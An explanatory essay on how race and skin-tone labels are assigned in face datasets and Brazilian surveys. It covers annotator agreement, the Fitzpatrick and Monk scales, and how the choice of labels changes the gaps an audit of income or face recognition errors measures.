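In *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit of commercial software that guesses gender from faces, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru labelled faces by skin tone instead of race. Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023) summarise their reasoning in *Skin Deep*, explaining that societies draw racial boundaries differently, while the software can use only visible features. Buolamwini and Gebru collected pictures of parliamentarians from three African and three European countries and had a dermatologist check the skin-tone labels.

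Some AI audits have labeled skin tone using the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. The scale originally had four types, intended for white people, and later gained two for darker skin. Critics say it still has too few dark tones.

The Monk Skin Tone scale, which Google released in 2022, has ten tones. Google designed it with Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist who, according to Barrett and colleagues, has studied how attitudes to skin tone from the time of slavery persist in the United States. Ten tones were a compromise. An older chart has 36, which Schumann and colleagues think would make annotators' work harder and their answers less consistent.

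FACET, a collection of photographs for testing computer vision systems, uses the Monk scale. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) point out that over 9,000 of FACET's images, about 10%, have no skin-tone label. An audit by skin tone has to leave those images out.

A computer can also calculate a skin tone from the colours in the picture. Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Skin Tone in the Wild*, give the usual formula:

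individual typology angle = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

Here L* is lightness, from 0 to 100, and b* is the position between blue and yellow. A higher angle means lighter skin. A patch of skin with an L* of 65 and a b* of 18 has an angle of about 40 degrees. If dimmer light lowers L* to 55 and leaves b* unchanged, the angle falls to about 16 degrees, although the skin is the same. The formula also leaves out the balance between red and green. Matias and colleagues accept such measurements under controlled lighting but consider them unreliable for ordinary photographs.

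### People who describe themselves

Self-reported labels don't require annotators to guess. Participants in Casual Conversations, a dataset that Caner Hazirbas and colleagues released in 2021, gave their own gender and age. But outside annotators labeled skin tone, both in this dataset and in its successor.

Schumann and colleagues, like Telles, say that the best measure depends on the purpose. Self-report is also expensive to collect, and images collected with it tend to be cleaner than those a system processes in use. Self-report is impossible for AI-generated faces because there is nobody to ask.

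Self-report can vary too, as the repeat interviews in Pelotas showed.

### Models that label millions of faces

LAION-400M is a collection of 400 million captioned images from the web that developers have used to train image models. Girrbach and colleagues wanted to measure how far its contents explain the biases of those models, which required labels for about 200 million pictures of people. No team of annotators could label that many, so they trained a classifier, a program that assigns each picture to a category:

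1. They searched the captions for words linked to seven race categories, including the names of countries. "Brazil" was one of the words for Latino.
2. They took a million cropped pictures of people for each category and had three AI models label every one. The models could also answer that the race was unclear.
3. They kept a picture only if all three models chose the same category and it matched the caption.
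4. They selected 25,000 of the remaining pictures per category, trained the classifier on most of them and then ran it on all 199,931,986 pictures of people.

Agreement between the three models and the caption was therefore required only for the pictures used to train and test the classifier. The classifier alone assigned the 200 million published labels.

To check the classifier's labels, two people labelled 648 of the pictures. The kappa between them was 0.654, and their average kappa with the classifier was 0.638, so the classifier agreed with a person almost as well as another person did. Girrbach and colleagues conclude that perceived race is "to a substantial degree subjective". The figures happen to be close to the 0.63 between Brazilian interviewers and respondents in 1995, but the categories and the mix of people were different. Girrbach and colleagues expect their agreement to be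 higher than in other studies because they picked the pictures according to the classifier's labels.

A classifier trained on annotators' race labels can reproduce their judgements in audits of images they never saw. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) tested whether asking image generators for a happy, sad or angry person changes who appears in the picture. They used a classifier trained on FairFace to assign a race to each of 56,000 generated faces. The FairFace crowd workers' ideas of what a Black or White person looks like therefore affected the results.

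### How closely do annotators agree on skin tone?

Schumann and colleagues ran the most extensive test of the Monk scale among these studies. They used 1,515 images of 19 people whose skin covered the full range of tones, photographed in good and bad light. Monk chose the image that best represented each person's skin and approved a rating for it. Each image then received 25 ratings, from five trained annotators in each of India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana.

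The study measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the people pictured rather than disagreement between annotators. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the five countries.

| Images | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| All images of each person | 0.86–0.94 |
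| The image that best represents each person | 0.90–0.96 |
| A matching image in difficult light | 0.82–0.95 |
| 86,809 faces in ordinary photographs | 0.875–0.91 |

The middle rating from the whole group was within one step of Monk's for 18 of the 19 people.

Annotators in different regions nevertheless used the scale in systematically different ways. In a smaller study by the same team, five professional photographers in India tended to choose tones 3 to 5 for one person, while five in the United States tended to choose tones 5 to 7. Such small groups could differ by chance, and their ratings differed significantly for only three images. The larger study is better evidence that region matters. It doesn't show why, but Schumann and colleagues suggest that cultural context explains the difference.

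They recommend at least ten annotators for difficult images, two from each of five regions. For good images, one from each region is probably enough. If the auditor knows where people will use the system, annotators from that region may be the best choice. An audit for Brazil would use Brazilian annotators, although the 1995 survey suggests that their labels might differ between Salvador and São Paulo.

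Annotators' ratings can have a high intraclass correlation even when the annotators don't usually choose the same tone. Matias and colleagues, mostly at the University of São Paulo, labelled 3,564 people on the Monk scale. One annotator rated everyone, using several images per person where available. Two others independently rated 1,000 of them, 100 from each tone. The annotators had a ten-page guide with instructions not to infer skin tone from race or lighting, and could compare each person with reference photographs.

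Raters chose exactly the same tone only 38.8% of the time, but were within one step of each other 88% of the time. The intraclass correlation was 0.939, partly because the sample contained equal numbers of very light, medium and very dark people, whose tones differed by much more than the raters typically disagreed. If everyone in the sample had been close to tone 5, the same one-step disagreements would have produced a much lower correlation.

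Whether 88% is good enough depends on how an auditor uses the labels. Two people choosing from ten tones at random would be within one step of each other 28% of the time, so the annotators did far better than chance. But suppose one annotator gives Marina, the imaginary woman from Belém, tone 4 and another gives her tone 5. They agree within one step, but if the auditor calls tones 1 to 4 "light" and the rest "dark", their labels fall in different groups.

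For the other 2,564 people, the dataset relies on the first annotator alone. Matias and colleagues also trained a model on the labels and used it to estimate the mix of skin tones in well-known face collections. They report that its predictions are within one step of the label about 90% of the time, with rarer tones given more weight. The human annotators agreed with each other about as closely, so the model can't be used to determine which of them was right.

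### Does the way of asking change the answer?

Many researchers have paid little attention to such disagreements. Barrett and colleagues reviewed 50 computer vision papers from 2017 to 2022 that labelled skin tone. Only nine described the labelling in detail, reported the mix of tones and analysed how uncertain the labels were. Of the other 41, at least 34 did not analyse uncertainty, eight did not name the scale, and seven did not make clear who did the labelling.

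Barrett and colleagues then ran an experiment with 165 annotators in the United States. Each person rated six images by marking a range on a line with colour samples underneath. A wide range meant the annotator was unsure. The researchers varied the scale (Fitzpatrick or Monk), its direction (light to dark or dark to light), and the images, which were either portraits or medical pictures of skin that did not show a whole face.

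Annotators agreed more about the portraits. Neither the scale nor its direction had a significant effect on agreement. Individual annotators were generally more certain, marking narrower ranges, when the scale ran from dark to light, except when they rated medical pictures on the Fitzpatrick scale. The choice of scale had no significant effect on certainty overall, but it did make a difference for portraits.

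The better agreement on portraits may not mean those ratings were more accurate. A face gives annotators more context, but it also lets them guess the person's race. If they choose a darker tone because they think someone is Black, they may agree because they share a stereotype. The label would then partly record race, which the skin-tone scale was supposed to avoid. Barrett and colleagues raise this possibility, but their experiment cannot test it because the two kinds of picture differed in other ways. For example, some annotators found the medical images unsettling.

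The annotators' own skin tone had no significant effect on their ratings, but this was a weak test because 78.2% of them were White and few had dark skin. All of them lived in the United States, so the result does not conflict with the regional differences that Schumann and colleagues found.

### Why two studies of generated faces disagree

For race categories, the highest agreement comes from generated faces. In *SynPain*, Taati, Muzammil and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to create pictures of people with and without pain, to test software for patients who cannot describe their pain. They requested faces from five groups (White, Black, South Asian, East Asian and Middle Eastern), mostly by naming nationalities, such as "Dutch" for White or "Nigerian" for Black.

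Two annotators then classified the faces and chose the intended group 93.0% and 90.5% of the time. Their kappa was 0.92, which, with five groups of equal size, corresponds to agreement on about 94% of faces.

Wei and colleagues got a much less reassuring result when they tested whether people could recognise the race categories in their audit. They showed 19 raters 300 generated faces, 50 from each of six groups, and asked for a first impression. The raters took 15 minutes on average, or about three seconds per face. Their labels matched the intended race for 96% of Asian faces, 97% of Black faces and 89% of White faces. But they labelled Middle Eastern faces as Indian more often than as Middle Eastern, and Latino faces as Middle Eastern about as often as Latino.

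SynPain has no Latino or mixed group, which removes one likely source of disagreement. That can't be the whole explanation, because both studies included Middle Eastern and Indian or South Asian faces, and only Wei's raters confused them. The images may also have differed, since Taati and colleagues used one generator, while Wei and colleagues used eight, some of which produced Indian faces that looked much like their Latino ones. Prompting for a nationality may also produce more stereotyped faces than prompting for a race. The raters' speed may matter too, and two annotators are too few to show how a larger group would answer.

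In both studies, an answer counted as correct if it matched the request given to the generator. The people in the pictures are generated and have no race or family history, so a "wrong" answer may mean that the generator drew an unconvincing Latino face and the rater described what was there. A high score shows that people recognise the generator's version of a group, but they might do much worse with real people from the same countries.

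Wei and colleagues conclude that people can't reliably tell these three groups apart by sight, and they merge them into one category, "Others". The merger is reasonable for their audit, but 19 raters and a set of generated faces are not enough to support the general claim. Their second piece of evidence is that the three groups overlap heavily in the numbers that the FairFace classifier uses to represent faces. This evidence is even weaker, because the overlap may reflect a weakness of the classifier and its training labels. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that, with the groups merged, their audit can't detect whether an image generator leaves out Latinos in particular.

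### Are middle categories the difficult ones?

In Brazil's 1995 survey, almost every disagreement involved pardo, but most of the datasets described here have no mixed category. Latino is the nearest equivalent in several of them, although it refers to a region whose people can look white, black, Indigenous, East Asian or a mix of these.

The two people who checked the LAION-400M labels often disagreed about Latino faces. They had trouble separating Latino from both White and Black, which is much like the problem with pardo. But they also disagreed about faces in categories that do not lie between White and Black, namely East Asian and Southeast Asian, and Middle Eastern and South Asian.

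Annotators therefore seem to disagree wherever two categories contain people who look alike. A middle category is more prone to this because it has similar-looking neighbours on both sides. Adding a "mixed" option to FairFace would give pardos a category, but it would also create new boundaries for annotators to disagree about. Leaving the option out makes pardos no easier to classify, since annotators still have to choose another label or discard the picture.

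### What happens to the faces nobody agrees on?

Dataset makers often treat disagreement as a defect and keep only the images on which all labelers agree. This filter would remove most ambiguous faces, such as the earlier example that 60% of workers would call Latino and 40% White, because three workers would agree on such a face only 28% of the time. They would agree 86% of the time on a more typical face that 95% of workers would put in the same category, so the filter would keep most faces of that kind.

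The filter that Girrbach and colleagues used kept 33.5% of the candidate pictures for Black but only 2.7% of those for Latino. Disagreement between the three models is only part of the reason. The word "Brazil" in a caption made a picture a candidate for Latino, but such a caption can accompany a picture of almost anyone. If all three models labeled a Brazilian Black or White, the filter rejected the picture. The Brazilians who remained were those whose appearance the models classified as Latino.

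The classifier then did well on test pictures that had passed the same agreement filter. It found 91% of the Latino pictures and was right about 92% of the pictures it labelled Latino, compared with 87% and 90% for White. But the filter had hidden how hard Latino was to label consistently. When two people labelled pictures from the wider collection, Latino was again among the groups with high disagreement.

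Discarding uncertain labels later in the process can also change the mix of people. Girrbach and colleagues tried accepting a race label only when the classifier was confident enough. This filter increased the share of people labelled White, who were already overrepresented. The filter did not change their main findings, so they kept all the predictions.

Filtering out cases where annotators disagree makes sense for training data, because a classifier needs clear examples to learn from, but it is riskier for a test set. An audit that includes only typical-looking members of each group cannot show how a system treats people near the boundaries, who in Brazil could include many pardos. An auditor can avoid this problem by keeping every annotator's answer and reporting the disputed cases separately.

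### What skin tone fixes and what it leaves out

A skin-tone scale lets an annotator describe Marina without deciding whether she is white, Latino or mixed. It also shows differences in tone within a racial group. Testing by tone can reveal that a camera fails on dark skin, even when the people affected belong to several races. The Monk scale gives auditors more steps than the Fitzpatrick scale.

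Moussi and colleagues chose perceived ethnicity over skin tone partly because lighting changes how skin looks. Their dataset includes two photographs of Barack Obama in which his skin looks like two different tones. They also note that European Union law protects people by racial or ethnic origin. Matias and colleagues agree that lighting is a serious problem, and say that someone with tone 10 may look like tone 3 under intense light.

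Trained annotators can partly correct for lighting. In the Monk scale study, their combined ratings were on average 0.78 steps from Monk's in both good and bad light. Lighting is therefore a stronger objection to formulas based on pixel colour than to trained annotators with several reference images.

A more basic limitation of skin-tone labels is that they leave out hair and facial features. Two people may both have tone 5, one with tightly curled hair and a broad nose and the other with straight hair and a narrow nose. Brazilians might well call the first preto and the second pardo or white, since *cor* covers more than skin. Face recognition software also uses facial features, so its errors may vary in ways that differences in skin tone don't account for.

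Barrett and colleagues found four papers that blurred the difference between race and skin tone by giving skin tones racial names. One used the category "Asian-skin", although hair, eyes and facial features also mattered to its test. Another sorted people into "Caucasians", "Yellows" and "Blacks". Some Brazilians have made the opposite mistake by reading the racial category amarela ("yellow") as a skin tone.

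An auditor who suspects that hair or face shape affects a system's errors needs separate labels for those features, similar to the visual scales that Brazil's federal prosecutors and public defenders recommended for quota panels.

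## How much does the measured gap depend on who assigns the label?

Inconsistent labels do little harm to an audit if the gap between groups is about the same whichever labels the auditor uses. Brazilian researchers have tested this for income, using surveys and job records with more than one racial label per person. Changing the labels widened the income gap by half in one survey but left it unchanged in another, even though one person in six changed category.

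### The 1995 income gap

In their sample of 4,000 people from the 1995 survey, Telles and Lim compared the incomes of people of the same age, sex and schooling who lived in similar places. Whites earned 17% more than pardos when people classified themselves, and 26% more when interviewers classified them. The gap between pardos and pretos hardly changed, with pretos earning 12% less than pardos by self-classification and 13% less by interviewer classification.

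The unadjusted income gap is also larger when interviewers assign the label. Among people who called themselves white, 44.4% were in the lowest income band, compared with 52.5% of those who called themselves pardo, a difference of 8.1 percentage points. With the interviewers' labels, the figures were 42.6% and 55.0%, a difference of 12.4 points.

The change comes from people whose two labels disagreed. The next table compares the adjusted income of people with each combination of labels to that of people whose labels were both pardo.

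| Person's own choice | Interviewer: white | Interviewer: pardo | Interviewer: preto |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | +26% (1,981 people) | −2% (247) | −57% (9) |
| Pardo | +26% (248) | reference (872) | −12% (108) |
| Preto | +12% (12) | −1% (213) | −13% (310) |

These percentages follow from the coefficients of Telles and Lim's income model. Their table differs in a few cells (for example, it has +4% where the coefficients give −2%), apparently because they added percentages that they should have multiplied.

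Two groups of almost equal size matter most. The 248 self-declared pardos whom interviewers called white earned as much as the people whom everyone called white. The 247 self-declared whites whom interviewers called pardo earned about as much as the people whom everyone called pardo. Self-classification therefore puts 248 well-paid people among the pardos and 247 poorly paid people among the whites, which brings the two averages closer together:

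- By self-classification, whites average 22% above the reference group and pardos 4% above it, and 1.22 / 1.04 = 1.17.
- By interviewer classification, whites average 25.6% above it and pardos 0.5% below it, and 1.256 / 0.995 = 1.26.

The size of the change is uncertain. The income estimate for the 248 is 1.8 times its standard error, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −2% to +62%. The survey also recorded income in only five broad bands. But together the six mismatched groups improved the model's fit by far more than chance would explain, so the choice of label seems to have mattered.

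### Did the interviewers see what employers see?

Telles and Lim prefer the larger figure, which is based on the interviewers' labels, because discrimination also depends on how other people classify someone. They add that the interviewers were mostly white and well educated, like many of the people who decide pay. The interviewers' labels also predicted income better than people's own labels did. Among people whom interviewers placed in the same category, income varied little with how they classified themselves, apart from two very small groups.

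That last argument is weaker than it looks, because Telles and Lim also conclude that interviewers gave lighter labels to people of higher status. This can create a gap even in a country where race has no effect on pay. For example, 100 people there might all be able to pass for either white or pardo, with half earning 2,000 reais a month and dressing accordingly, and the other half earning 1,000. If interviewers call the well-dressed half white and the rest pardo, they will find that whites earn twice as much as pardos, and their labels will predict income perfectly, but only because income influenced the labels.

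Adjusting for schooling removes only part of this problem. Telles and Lim sorted people into three broad levels of education, and people at the same level can still differ in clothes, speech and confidence.

Researchers elsewhere have also judged racial labels by how much inequality they explain. Junia Howell and Michael Emerson compared five ways of classifying Americans, and Contexts' *Measuring Race to Measure Inequality* reports that a scheme with five racial groups explained the most variation in income, education and self-rated health, while skin tone explained the least. This comparison is useful for describing inequality, but it does not show that the labels that best predict these outcomes are unaffected by them.

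### What employers write down

Brazilian firms must report each employee's race to the government, and most appear to do so without asking the employee. These records come from employers, whose perceptions Telles and Lim wanted to approximate by using interviewers as a proxy.

In *Perceptions of Race in the Labor Market*, Sant'Anna, Sardoschau and Schmeißer (2026) linked the records for 2003–2015 to about 330,000 workers who had at some point run for political office. Candidates declare their own race and supply a standard photograph. The researchers used a computer to calculate skin tone from the photographs, so they could compare each worker's race in the records with their declared race and skin tone. They combined pretos and pardos as "non-white".

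Employers' labels clearly varied with status. At the same skin tone, university-educated workers were about 10 percentage points more likely to be recorded as white by their employer than workers who had not reached high school. Within the same firm and occupation, the difference was about 3 points. This supports the suspicion about the 1995 interviewers. But if employers also see educated workers as whiter, an interviewer who does the same is reproducing the perception that affects pay, which is partly based on signs of class.

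Unlike in 1995, the income gap was smaller when someone else assigned the label. Non-white workers earned 14.8% less than whites by the employer's label and 16.3% less by self-declaration, adjusting only for the year. One possible reason is that the employers' labels were noisier. When workers changed jobs, the new employer put 23% of them in a different category from the old one, and random mistakes tend to shrink a gap. The samples also differ. This one covers political candidates with formal private-sector jobs, among whom the racial wage gap was 10 percentage points smaller than among other workers.

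Each label was associated with a pay gap that the other did not explain. Among workers in the same job at the same firm, with the same age, sex and education, those whose employer classified them as non-white earned 1.7% less than workers who described themselves the same way but were classified as white. Workers who called themselves non-white earned 1.5% less than those who called themselves white but had the same label from their employer.

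Sant'Anna and colleagues used the photographs to produce a third figure. Skin one standard deviation darker went with 2.6% lower pay and raised the chance of a non-white label by 11 percentage points. They divided the first number by the second (0.026 / 0.11) and got a pay gap of about 23.5% between workers seen as non-white and those seen as white. This is the effect of the employer's perception only if skin tone influences pay solely through the racial category. They accept that this assumption may be false, because an employer could favour lighter skin among workers he considers equally white.

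Economists usually adjust a wage gap for education and occupation, and attribute the part that disappears to differences in qualifications or jobs. With the full set of adjustments, the 14.8% gap fell to 2.1%. Sant'Anna and colleagues argue that this interpretation overstates the role of qualifications. Education also affects whom employers see as white, so comparing only equally educated workers removes part of the variation in perceived race along with the difference in skills.

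In *Wage Discrimination when Identity is Subjective*, Cornwell, Rivera and Schmutte (2017) followed workers whose recorded race changed when they changed employers. Pay rose for workers reclassified from non-white to white and fell by a similar amount for those reclassified from white to non-white. As much as 40% of the racial wage gap remained after they controlled for every personal characteristic that stays the same across jobs, including ancestry. They also tested and rejected recording errors as an explanation for the result.

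This is stronger evidence than a comparison of different people, but it does not establish whether the label or the higher pay came first. An employer may pay someone more because he sees her as white, or a personnel office may write "white" because she has a senior job. The second possibility is realistic, since Sant'Anna and colleagues found that employers were more likely to record new workers as white if their previous job had paid more.

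### Six measures, or only two categories

Bailey, Loveman and Muniz (2012), in *Measures of "Race" and the Analysis of Racial Inequality in Brazil*, compared six ways of recording race in the 2002 national survey. Depending on the method, the same sample had a white majority or a black one. As in 1995, earnings gaps were larger when interviewers assigned the labels than when people chose their own. The gaps were widest among high earners, and people classified as black had a larger wage penalty than those classified as brown.

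The measured gap also depends on the number of categories. Some scholars want to analyse Brazil in black and white, without pardo. Loveman, Muniz and Bailey (2012), in *Brazil in black and white?*, found that when a survey gives people only those two options, the population looks whiter and more unequal, because many better-off mixed-race people choose white. *Unmixing for Race Making in Brazil* reports that almost half of its mixed-race sample chose white when they had to pick one of two categories.

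The measured gap can grow when people who earn less than the average white are moved into the white category. Suppose 50 whites earn 200 each, 20 pardos earn 140, 20 pardos earn 80, and 10 pretos earn 80. Whites earn 1.9 times the average of everyone else. If a forced choice moves the better-paid pardos into the white group, without changing anyone's pay, the white average falls from 200 to 183. But the average for everyone else falls further, from 104 to 80, so whites now earn 2.3 times as much.

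When an audit's labels include White and Black but no mixed category, the gap between the two groups also depends on which pardos the annotators assign to each.

### When many people change category and the gap stays the same

Muniz and Bailey found that changes in people's racial category had almost no effect on the pay gap in the survey that interviewed people twice, nine months apart. They used the same pay figures with both sets of labels, so only changes of category could alter the result. Although 16% of people had moved between white and non-white, whites earned 1.77 times as much as non-whites by the first set of labels and 1.78 times as much by the second.

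About as many people joined the white category as left it, and their average hourly earnings were almost the same, at 7.80 reais for those who joined and 7.65 for those who left, so the two flows cancelled out. People who stayed white earned an average of 12.16 reais an hour, and people who stayed non-white earned 6.22.

Muniz and Bailey then calculated what the ratio would have been if people had moved in only one direction. If nobody had left the white category, it would still have been 1.78. The people who joined earned less than the average white but more than the average non-white, so their move lowered both averages by about the same proportion. If nobody had joined, the ratio would have been 1.82. The forced choice between black and white could have a larger effect because it moved a much bigger share of pardos, many of them well off.

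The 1995 survey also had two flows of almost equal size, 248 people and 247, yet the gap grew by half. The difference is that people who got a lighter label from the interviewer than they gave themselves earned about a quarter more than those who got a darker one, whereas in the linked survey the two groups earned nearly the same. The linked survey is also a different kind of test, because it compared two answers from the same household rather than an observer's label with a person's own.

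Other results suggest that labels make little difference. In *Inconsistências e consequências da variável raça para a mensuração de desigualdades*, Muniz (2016) analysed 2,039 people from the 2002 survey, which recorded race by the person's own choice, the interviewer's label, a comparison with photographs, and the colour of the darkest direct ancestor. When he dropped everyone whose category depended on the method, the share of inequality that lay between rather than within racial groups rose from 11% to 18% for household goods and from 3% to 5% for schooling. Neither increase was statistically significant, and Muniz concludes that uncertain classification has little influence on racial inequality.

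His own averages suggest that the gap does depend on the method of classification. By the census question, whites had 1.3 more years of schooling than pardos. Among people whose category stayed the same under all four methods, whites had 2.3 more. Part of the reason is that people who count as white by every method are a select group with no darker parent or grandparent. But a one-year increase in the gap is hard to call unimportant, and a result that misses statistical significance in a sample this small doesn't show that there is no effect.

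The health survey in Pelotas offers a clearer case of stability. Muniz and Bastos (2017), in *Classificatory volatility and (in)consistency of racial inequality*, report rates of smoking and toothache by both kinds of label, with pretos and pardos combined:

| Condition and source of label | Whites | Pretos and pardos | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking, interviewer | 25.9% | 31.2% | 5.3 points |
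| Smoking, self | 25.8% | 31.0% | 5.2 points |
| Toothache, interviewer | 16.5% | 24.0% | 7.5 points |
| Toothache, self | 16.2% | 24.1% | 7.9 points |

In Pelotas, more than 80% of people called themselves white, and interviewers also called more than 80% white. Merging pretos with pardos removed every disagreement between those two categories. Interviewers also can't see a toothache, so it is unlikely to influence the label they assign the way signs of wealth might.

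Muniz and Bastos also simulated what would happen if all Brazilians were classified by the standards of the South or of the North. Whites' average income was 2.5 times that of non-whites by southern standards and 2.6 times by northern ones. They conclude that the overall pattern of inequality holds when the classification changes, but they acknowledge that researchers have not reached a consensus and that the answer may depend on the time, the place and the outcome. Their conclusion is sound for the question of whether Brazil is racially unequal, since whites fare better under every method, but it is less useful for determining the size of a gap, such as whether it is 17% or 26%.

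### The same arithmetic in an audit

An error rate can replace income in this comparison. Suppose that an AI system's error rate depends on how people classify themselves, and is 1% for whites, 3% for pardos and 5% for pretos. This might happen if the system reacts to how people describe themselves in writing. Suppose also that the auditor doesn't have people's own labels and relies on observers who disagree with them exactly as the interviewers did in 1995.

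Those interviewers called 427 people preto. Of these, 310 called themselves preto, 108 called themselves pardo and nine called themselves white. The expected number of errors in the group is:

(310 × 5%) + (108 × 3%) + (9 × 1%) = 18.8

The auditor will therefore report an error rate of 18.8 / 427 = 4.4% for pretos, although the rate for people who call themselves preto is 5%. The next table gives the results for all three groups. Its last column shows the reverse case, in which error rates vary with the observers' labels, perhaps because the system responds to appearance, but the auditor groups people by self-classification.

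| Group | Rate by the label that errors follow | Errors follow self-classification, auditor uses observers' labels | Errors follow observers' labels, auditor uses self-classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Pardo | 3.0% | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| Preto | 5.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% |
| Gap between preto and white | 4.0 points | 3.2 points | 2.9 points |

Using the wrong label reduces the measured gap by a fifth in the first case and by more than a quarter in the second. It cannot increase the gap here, because each reported rate is a weighted average of 1%, 3% and 5%, so no two groups can differ by more than four points. Telles and Lim's explanation of the income figures follows the same pattern as the last column. If pay depends on how others see someone, grouping people by self-classification mixes the groups and understates the gap.

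### How labels can create a gap

That calculation assumes that errors depend only on the self-declared group, so all self-declared pardos have a 3% error rate, including those whom observers call preto. The result can be very different if something other than race affects both the errors and the labels.

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 images of pardos and 1,000 of pretos, and 20% of each set is underexposed. The system makes errors on 6% of the underexposed images and 1% of the others, regardless of who is in them. Each group then has 12 errors on its 200 underexposed images and eight on its other 800, so both groups have the same error rate of 20 in 1,000, or 2.0%.

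Underexposure also makes skin look darker. If annotators mistake half of the underexposed pardos for pretos, 100 images change groups and take their six errors with them:

| Group as labelled | Images | Underexposed | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pardo | 900 | 100 | 14 | 1.6% |
| Preto | 1,100 | 300 | 26 | 2.4% |

The audit now shows an error rate 50% higher for pretos than for pardos, although the system performs equally well on both groups. If the annotators had relabelled 100 pardos at random, about two errors would have moved with them, and both rates would have stayed at 2.0%. If they had mistaken 100 underexposed pretos for pardos, the audit would have shown a higher error rate for pardos.

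Underexposure affects both the outcome and the label, as signs of wealth may have done in 1995. An auditor who notices this can remove the false gap by comparing only images with the same exposure. But if a camera underexposes dark skin more often, this adjustment also hides part of the harm that the auditor wants to measure, as can happen with education and wages.

### What decides whether the gap moves

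In all of these cases, the effect on a group's average depends on how many people join it and how much they differ from those already there:

new average = old average + newcomers' share of the enlarged group × (newcomers' average − old average)

For the pretos in the underexposure example, this gives 2.0% + (100 / 1,100) × (6.0% − 2.0%) = 2.4%. A similar calculation applies to the group that people leave.

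If mislabeling is unrelated to the outcome within each true group, it can shrink the largest gap between groups but can't widen it. If mislabeled people have unusually high or low outcomes for their group, the gap may shrink, grow, reverse or appear where none exists. The amount of disagreement between labels is therefore a poor guide to how much the gap is distorted. More people changed category in the linked survey (16%) than had one white and one pardo label in 1995 (12%), but only the 1995 gap changed much.

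To find out which situation applies, an auditor needs two labels for each person and an error rate for each combination of labels, as in the income table for 1995. This requires a large test set. In the 1995 survey, interviewers classified 108 self-declared pardos as preto. A group of that size would produce about three errors at a 3% error rate and about five at 5%, which is too small a difference to show whether errors vary with self-declared or perceived race.

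The audits by the National Physical Laboratory and by Khan and Stinson each had race labels from only one source, so we cannot use them to test how much the gap depends on who assigns the label. Their error rates could have been higher, lower or about the same with labels from another source.

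## What happens when a face recognition test uses Brazil's own categories?

Brazilian politicians must declare their colour or race when they register as candidates, and many of them appear in public videos. In *UFPR-PEs*, Diano, Biesseck and colleagues (2026) used these declarations and videos to build a face recognition test at the Federal University of Paraná. Its race labels, which include pardo, come from election records instead of annotators. Diano and colleagues believe it is the first large test of racial bias in face recognition to use such records, and they say earlier tests had no pardo category. Sant'Anna and colleagues also matched candidates' photographs to their declared race, but they were studying wages and did not test any recognition software.

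Diano and colleagues translate the other census categories into English but leave "parda" in Portuguese. They argue that "mixed-race" and "multiracial" would imply mixed ancestry, whereas the Brazilian category implies nothing about descent, and people with the same ancestors can declare different categories. The census rules do allow this, but the category is more closely tied to descent than Diano and colleagues suggest, since IBGE's definition mentions mixture. "Mixed-race" would still mislead, because the definition does not require mixture.

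### How the test works

The reference set contains 70,861 official portraits, one per person, which politicians submitted when they registered with the Superior Electoral Court. The test images come from 10,811 videos of 5,103 of these politicians. The researchers cut each video to 30 seconds, and a program picked out the faces that resembled the politician's portrait. Annotators then checked every frame, removing other people and restoring frames the program had wrongly discarded. This left 547,519 frames, about 107 per politician. Many are blurred or show a face from the side. The researchers kept these so the test would resemble real conditions.

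They tested one model, which turns each face into a list of 512 numbers. It compares two lists, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. The software identifies someone in a frame by finding the portrait with the highest similarity. Diano and colleagues also used similarity to sort the frames into three levels of difficulty.

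| Frames | Similarity to the person's own portrait | Number | Right person ranked first | Right person in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.60 or more | 240,085 | 99.97% | 100.00% |
| Medium | between 0.30 and 0.60 | 280,008 | 98.97% | 99.98% |
| Hard | 0.30 or less | 27,426 | 19.10% | 41.49% |
| All | | 547,519 | 95.41% | 97.06% |

On easy and medium frames, the software was nearly perfect for every racial group. On hard frames, it did best with whites. It did less well with pretos and pardos, whose results were almost the same, and worst with the amarela and Indigenous groups.

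In that test, the right person was always among the portraits. Diano and colleagues also ran an open-set test, in which the person might be missing and the software had to determine whether to return a match, as in the British police searches. In this test, accuracy was highest for the Indigenous group, lowest for the amarela group, and close to the average for the others. The order of the groups by accuracy therefore changed with the task, even though the model was the same.

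### Frames that are hard by definition

Diano and colleagues conclude that gaps between groups depend on image quality. But they set their difficulty levels by how well a model matched each frame to the right portrait, not by blur, angle or lighting, and then tested a model on the same task. They do not name the model that did the sorting, though they chose thresholds common for systems of the type they tested.

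Suppose Marina, the imaginary woman from Belém, wins a seat on the city council. In one frame of her video, her face has a similarity of 0.65 to her own portrait and at most 0.35 to anyone else's, so the software identifies her correctly and the frame counts as easy. In another frame, her similarity to her own portrait is only 0.20. A stranger's portrait scores higher, so the software picks the stranger and the frame counts as hard. Sorting frames by these similarity scores almost guarantees high accuracy on the easy ones and low accuracy on the hard ones.

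The sorting also explains why, on hard frames, a true pair (two images of the same person) scored higher than a false pair only 44% of the time, which is worse than chance. The true pairs were in that group because they had low scores, but the false pairs were not selected by score.

Hard frames make up 5% of the total but account for 88% of the identification errors. A group's overall error rate depends mainly on what share of its frames are hard, and Diano and colleagues instead report accuracy within each difficulty level. For example, the software could be right on 99.5% of easy and medium frames and 19% of hard frames, whatever the person's race. If 3% of white people's frames and 9% of pardo people's frames were hard, the overall error rates would be 2.9% for white people and 7.7% for pardo people, even though there was no gap at any level.

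Small sample sizes are another problem. Frames from the same video resemble each other, so 100 frames of one person provide much less information than one frame each of 100 people. If the benchmark had the same racial mix as the 2022 census, it would include about 31 Indigenous politicians and 20 in the amarela category, with roughly 165 and 110 hard frames respectively. A few bad videos could determine either group's result, which may be why the Indigenous group ranked near the bottom in one test and at the top in the other.

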